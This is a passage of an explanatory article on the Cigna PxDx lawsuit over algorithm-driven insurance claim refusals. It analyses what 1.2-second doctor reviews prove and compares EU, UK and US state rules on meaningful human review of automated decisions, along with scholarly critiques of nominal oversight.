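| Unpaid benefits, under federal law | Cigna owed them the payments it refused | Dismissed for all six, who hadn't identified terms in their plans that covered the treatments |
| Breach of duty, under federal law | Their plans promised that a medical director would decide what was medically necessary | Continues for three |
| Unfair competition, under California law | State law allows only a licensed professional to refuse care as medically unnecessary | Continues for two |

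Cigna argued that it had kept its promise because medical directors used PxDx to make the refusals. The judge held that a plan that requires a medical director to decide can't reasonably be read as letting an algorithm decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button". He also wrote that doctors who spent 1.2 seconds on each request, as the patients alleged, couldn't even provide oversight.

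The first of these statements interprets the plan and the second assumes the patients' figure is true, so neither is a finding about what Cigna's doctors did. The order contains one conclusion based on evidence, which favoured Cigna. A Cigna medical officer stated under oath that the company sends a separate letter after every PxDx refusal, that it had no record of one for three of the patients, and that PxDx had therefore not reviewed their claims. The patients offered no contrary evidence, and the judge accepted the statement.

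The court also did not find that the refusals were wrong. The surviving claims concern how Cigna made its decisions, so the patients could win even if a careful doctor would have refused all their bills. The main remedy would then be an order for Cigna to change its process.

The patients chose not to file a new complaint, which left the benefits claim out of the case. By August 2026 Cigna had produced nearly 2.1 million pages of documents, and lawyers had questioned several of its witnesses, according to the *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026). That filing names only two of the patients as plaintiffs. Under the timetable both sides proposed, the patients would ask the court by 29 October 2026 to let them represent a wider group, and arguments over that request would run until March 2027. The trial date is 30 November 2027.

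Another group of patients is suing Cigna over PxDx in Connecticut. A lawsuit against UnitedHealth over the nH Predict algorithm has also survived a major challenge and forced the company to turn over internal information (Potter, 2026, *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands*).

### What a short review time proves

At an ordinary reading speed of 250 words a minute, a person reads five words in 1.2 seconds. If the 1.2-second figure is accurate, Cigna's doctors can't have read most of the files.

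The figure of 1.2 seconds per claim is an average. At that rate, a batch of 50 takes one minute, whether the doctor spends 50 seconds on one unusual claim and ten seconds submitting the other 49, or spends the whole minute answering an email. To tell these cases apart, the court would need to know which files each doctor opened and what appeared on the screen.

A short review time is also less damning if there was little to read. If a batch contained 50 vitamin D tests with the same diagnosis code, a doctor could confirm in a minute that the code wasn't on the list. That would be a real check of the software's matching, but not of whether each patient needed the test, and Cigna told van Terheyden it was refusing to pay because the test wasn't needed.

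Longer review times prove even less, because a doctor can leave a file open during lunch. If a court treated ten minutes as proof of a review, an insurer could make its software wait ten minutes before accepting a signature. Review times are therefore most useful for showing that no real review took place. To show that one did, a company needs other evidence, such as questions the reviewer asked, recommendations the reviewer overrode, or results from tests with planted errors. ProPublica's figures cover only refusals, so they don't reveal whether Cigna's doctors ever overrode the software.

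### What European rules ask of a reviewer

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly serious effects on them. It makes exceptions for contracts, explicit consent and decisions that a specific law permits. The article doesn't apply to decisions that a person has properly reviewed, so a company can avoid the restrictions by adding a reviewer.

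EU regulators warned in their 2018 guidelines, quoted in AEPD's *Evaluating human intervention in automated decisions*, that an organisation can't escape Article 22 by "fabricating human involvement". If someone routinely applies the machine's output without any real influence on the result, the decision still counts as automated. The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data. A process like the one Cigna's former employees describe, in which doctors never saw the patient's records, would fail this test.

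European courts have applied the article quite strictly. In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal heard the cases of drivers Uber had dismissed for alleged fraud. Uber said its staff had reviewed the decisions, but the court found their involvement little more than symbolic, partly because the company hadn't shown their qualifications. Later that year, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on the score. By that reasoning, an AI recommendation that reviewers almost always follow might itself count as the decision, even if a person signs it afterwards.

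The EU's AI Act adds duties for systems it classes as high-risk, such as those used in hiring and lending. Under Article 14, developers must build these systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret the output, override that output and stop the system. Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. A July 2026 amendment postponed these duties to 2 December 2027, or 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, so no company has yet had to show that its reviewers meet this standard.

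The UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 defines a solely automated decision as one with no "meaningful human involvement". It permits such decisions more widely than EU law does, provided that people can contest them and obtain human intervention. This gives companies less reason to add a reviewer in name only, except when they use sensitive data such as health records, for which the older restrictions largely remain. Under guidance from the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data regulator, reviewers should weigh the recommendation, consider other factors, and have the authority and competence to go against it. If they routinely agree with the system and can't show that they genuinely assessed its output, the ICO may treat their decisions as automated. This test is sensible because it doesn't rely on the agreement rate alone.

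### What US states require

US state laws on health insurance are narrower and more specific. The California law in the Cigna case allows only a licensed physician or health professional who is "competent to evaluate the specific clinical issues involved" to refuse care as medically unnecessary. A 2024 amendment, which took effect after the refusals in the lawsuit, explicitly applies this rule to AI. The professional must consider the treating doctor's recommendation and the patient's medical history and individual circumstances. An Arizona law that took effect in mid-2026 requires a medical director to review each such refusal individually and use independent medical judgement, without relying solely on anyone else's recommendation.

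Cigna argued that federal law on employee benefits overrode California's requirement. Judge Drozd disagreed, on the grounds that the requirement regulates insurance, which federal law leaves to the states. The requirement regulates insurance by preventing Californians from buying a cheaper plan that uses a machine to decide what is medically necessary. This is a drawback because some people might reasonably want such a plan for vitamin D tests, though probably not for cancer treatment.

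The rules resemble each other on competence and authority but differ on time and records.

| | Competence | Authority | Time | Records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR and 2018 guidelines | Able to assess all the relevant data | To change the decision | No minimum for a review | The degree of human involvement, in an assessment of the system's risks |
| EU AI Act | Training, and an understanding of the system's limits | To override the output or stop the system | No minimum | Automatic logs, kept for at least six months |
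| UK guidance | Able to interpret and question the output | To go against the recommendation | No minimum | Evidence of genuine assessment, including how often reviewers disagree and why |
| California | A licence, and knowledge of the clinical issue | Only this person may refuse care | Usually five business days at most, or 72 hours if urgent | Written reasons, with the reviewer's name and telephone number for the treating doctor |

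None of these rules sets a minimum time for reading a file, but California sets a maximum for reaching a decision. Missing that deadline clearly breaks the rule, while a two-second review is a violation only if someone can show that it wasn't a real review. An insurer worried about penalties would therefore focus more on speed. A fixed minimum would be a poor remedy because it would waste time on simple files and be easy to fake. A daily limit on each reviewer's cases would be harder to fake. If a typical file takes ten minutes to read, the limit for an eight-hour day should be no more than 48 files.

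### Mistaken assumptions about oversight

Legal scholars have criticised the European rules for requiring a human without saying enough about what makes the human useful. Levitina (2024), in *Humans in automated decision-making under the GDPR and AI Act*, argues that both laws neglect the quality of oversight and how overseers fit into an organisation's governance. Wagner and Kuebler (2025), introducing a collection of research on the subject, call for something better than mere "human approval".

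The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which monitors how EU institutions use personal data, makes the most detailed version of this criticism. Its paper *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) lists 12 assumptions that the EDPS considers flawed. Two are about the technology, such as the assumption that a system will hand unusual cases over to a person. Seven are about how people and machines work together, including the assumptions that reviewers have the authority to decide and a proper way to override the system. The last three are that reviewers know what to do, are able to do it and have "fitting intentions".

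Experiments and studies of bail judges also cast doubt on several of these assumptions, including that explanations improve oversight and that a person and a machine together do better than either alone. But the assumptions aren't always false, since the dermatology physicians did become more accurate with an AI's help.

The EDPS paper also sets a higher standard than the law. It defines oversight as meaningful only if it improves the quality of the decisions, whereas the GDPR guidelines require the reviewer to have the authority, competence and information to change them. A judge who studied every file but made the decisions worse by overriding the algorithm would meet the legal standard but not the EDPS's. The higher standard is better for deciding whether a review is worth paying for, but it would be difficult to enforce because a regulator would have to know which decisions were right.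 The EDPS says it isn't offering a legal interpretation.

The EDPS (2026) later published a checklist saying that oversight should be more formal and robust where the risk to people is high, and can be lighter elsewhere. The checklist applies to EU institutions, but the law firm DLA Piper also recommends it to companies preparing for the AI Act. Under this approach, an insurer might justify a quick check when it refuses to cover a skin peel, but not when it refuses to cover an operation.

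### Scapegoats and named reviewers

Critics also worry that rules requiring a human reviewer provide someone to blame. In *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop*, Chiodo, Müller and colleagues (2025) compare arrangements in which a person only monitors a system, acts once at the end, or exchanges information with it throughout. They classify the ways these arrangements fail, which can involve faults in the AI, the workflow or the screen as well as in the person. They want the law to consider the arrangement before it assigns responsibility, because many of these faults are outside the reviewer's control. Most approval rules describe a reviewer who acts once at the end, and that person may be unable to correct anything that went wrong earlier.

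The EDPS shares this concern. It cites Elish's idea of the moral crumple zone and says organisations shouldn't use oversight to deflect accountability for a system's decisions. *Effective Human Oversight of Automated Decision Making Systems* (2025), a summary by the law firm Fox Rothschild, says the EDPS also wants reviewers to be able to act independently "without fear of repercussions".

There are still good reasons to name the person responsible for a decision. A treating doctor in California who thinks a refusal is wrong can call the person responsible for it instead of arguing with a department. Accountability can also improve the review, as it did in the flight-simulator experiment by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick. And if nobody is named, each person involved can say that somebody else, or the software, made the decision.

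The medical director who signed Van Terheyden's refusal letter refused about 60,000 claims in a single month. Van Terheyden could see from the signature who was formally responsible, but it also wrongly suggested that the director had considered his case. ProPublica named three such doctors, but the patients sued two Cigna companies and none of the doctors.

Suing the company makes sense if the allegations are true, because no individual doctor could have fixed the problem and management decided whether to hire more. Reviewing 300,000 claims for ten minutes each takes 50,000 hours, or more than 150 doctors working full-time for two months. Alan Muney, the former Cigna executive whose team created the PxDx list, told ProPublica that reviewing each refusal manually would mean hiring many more medical directors and wouldn't be efficient.

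Naming a reviewer in the record is fair when that person had the file, the time to read it and the power to disagree. The reviewer can then reasonably face a penalty for signing without looking, but not for an honest override that turns out badly. The record could also name the manager who set the reviewer's caseload, so that a court or regulator would know whom to ask if a reviewer signed 3,000 refusals in a day.
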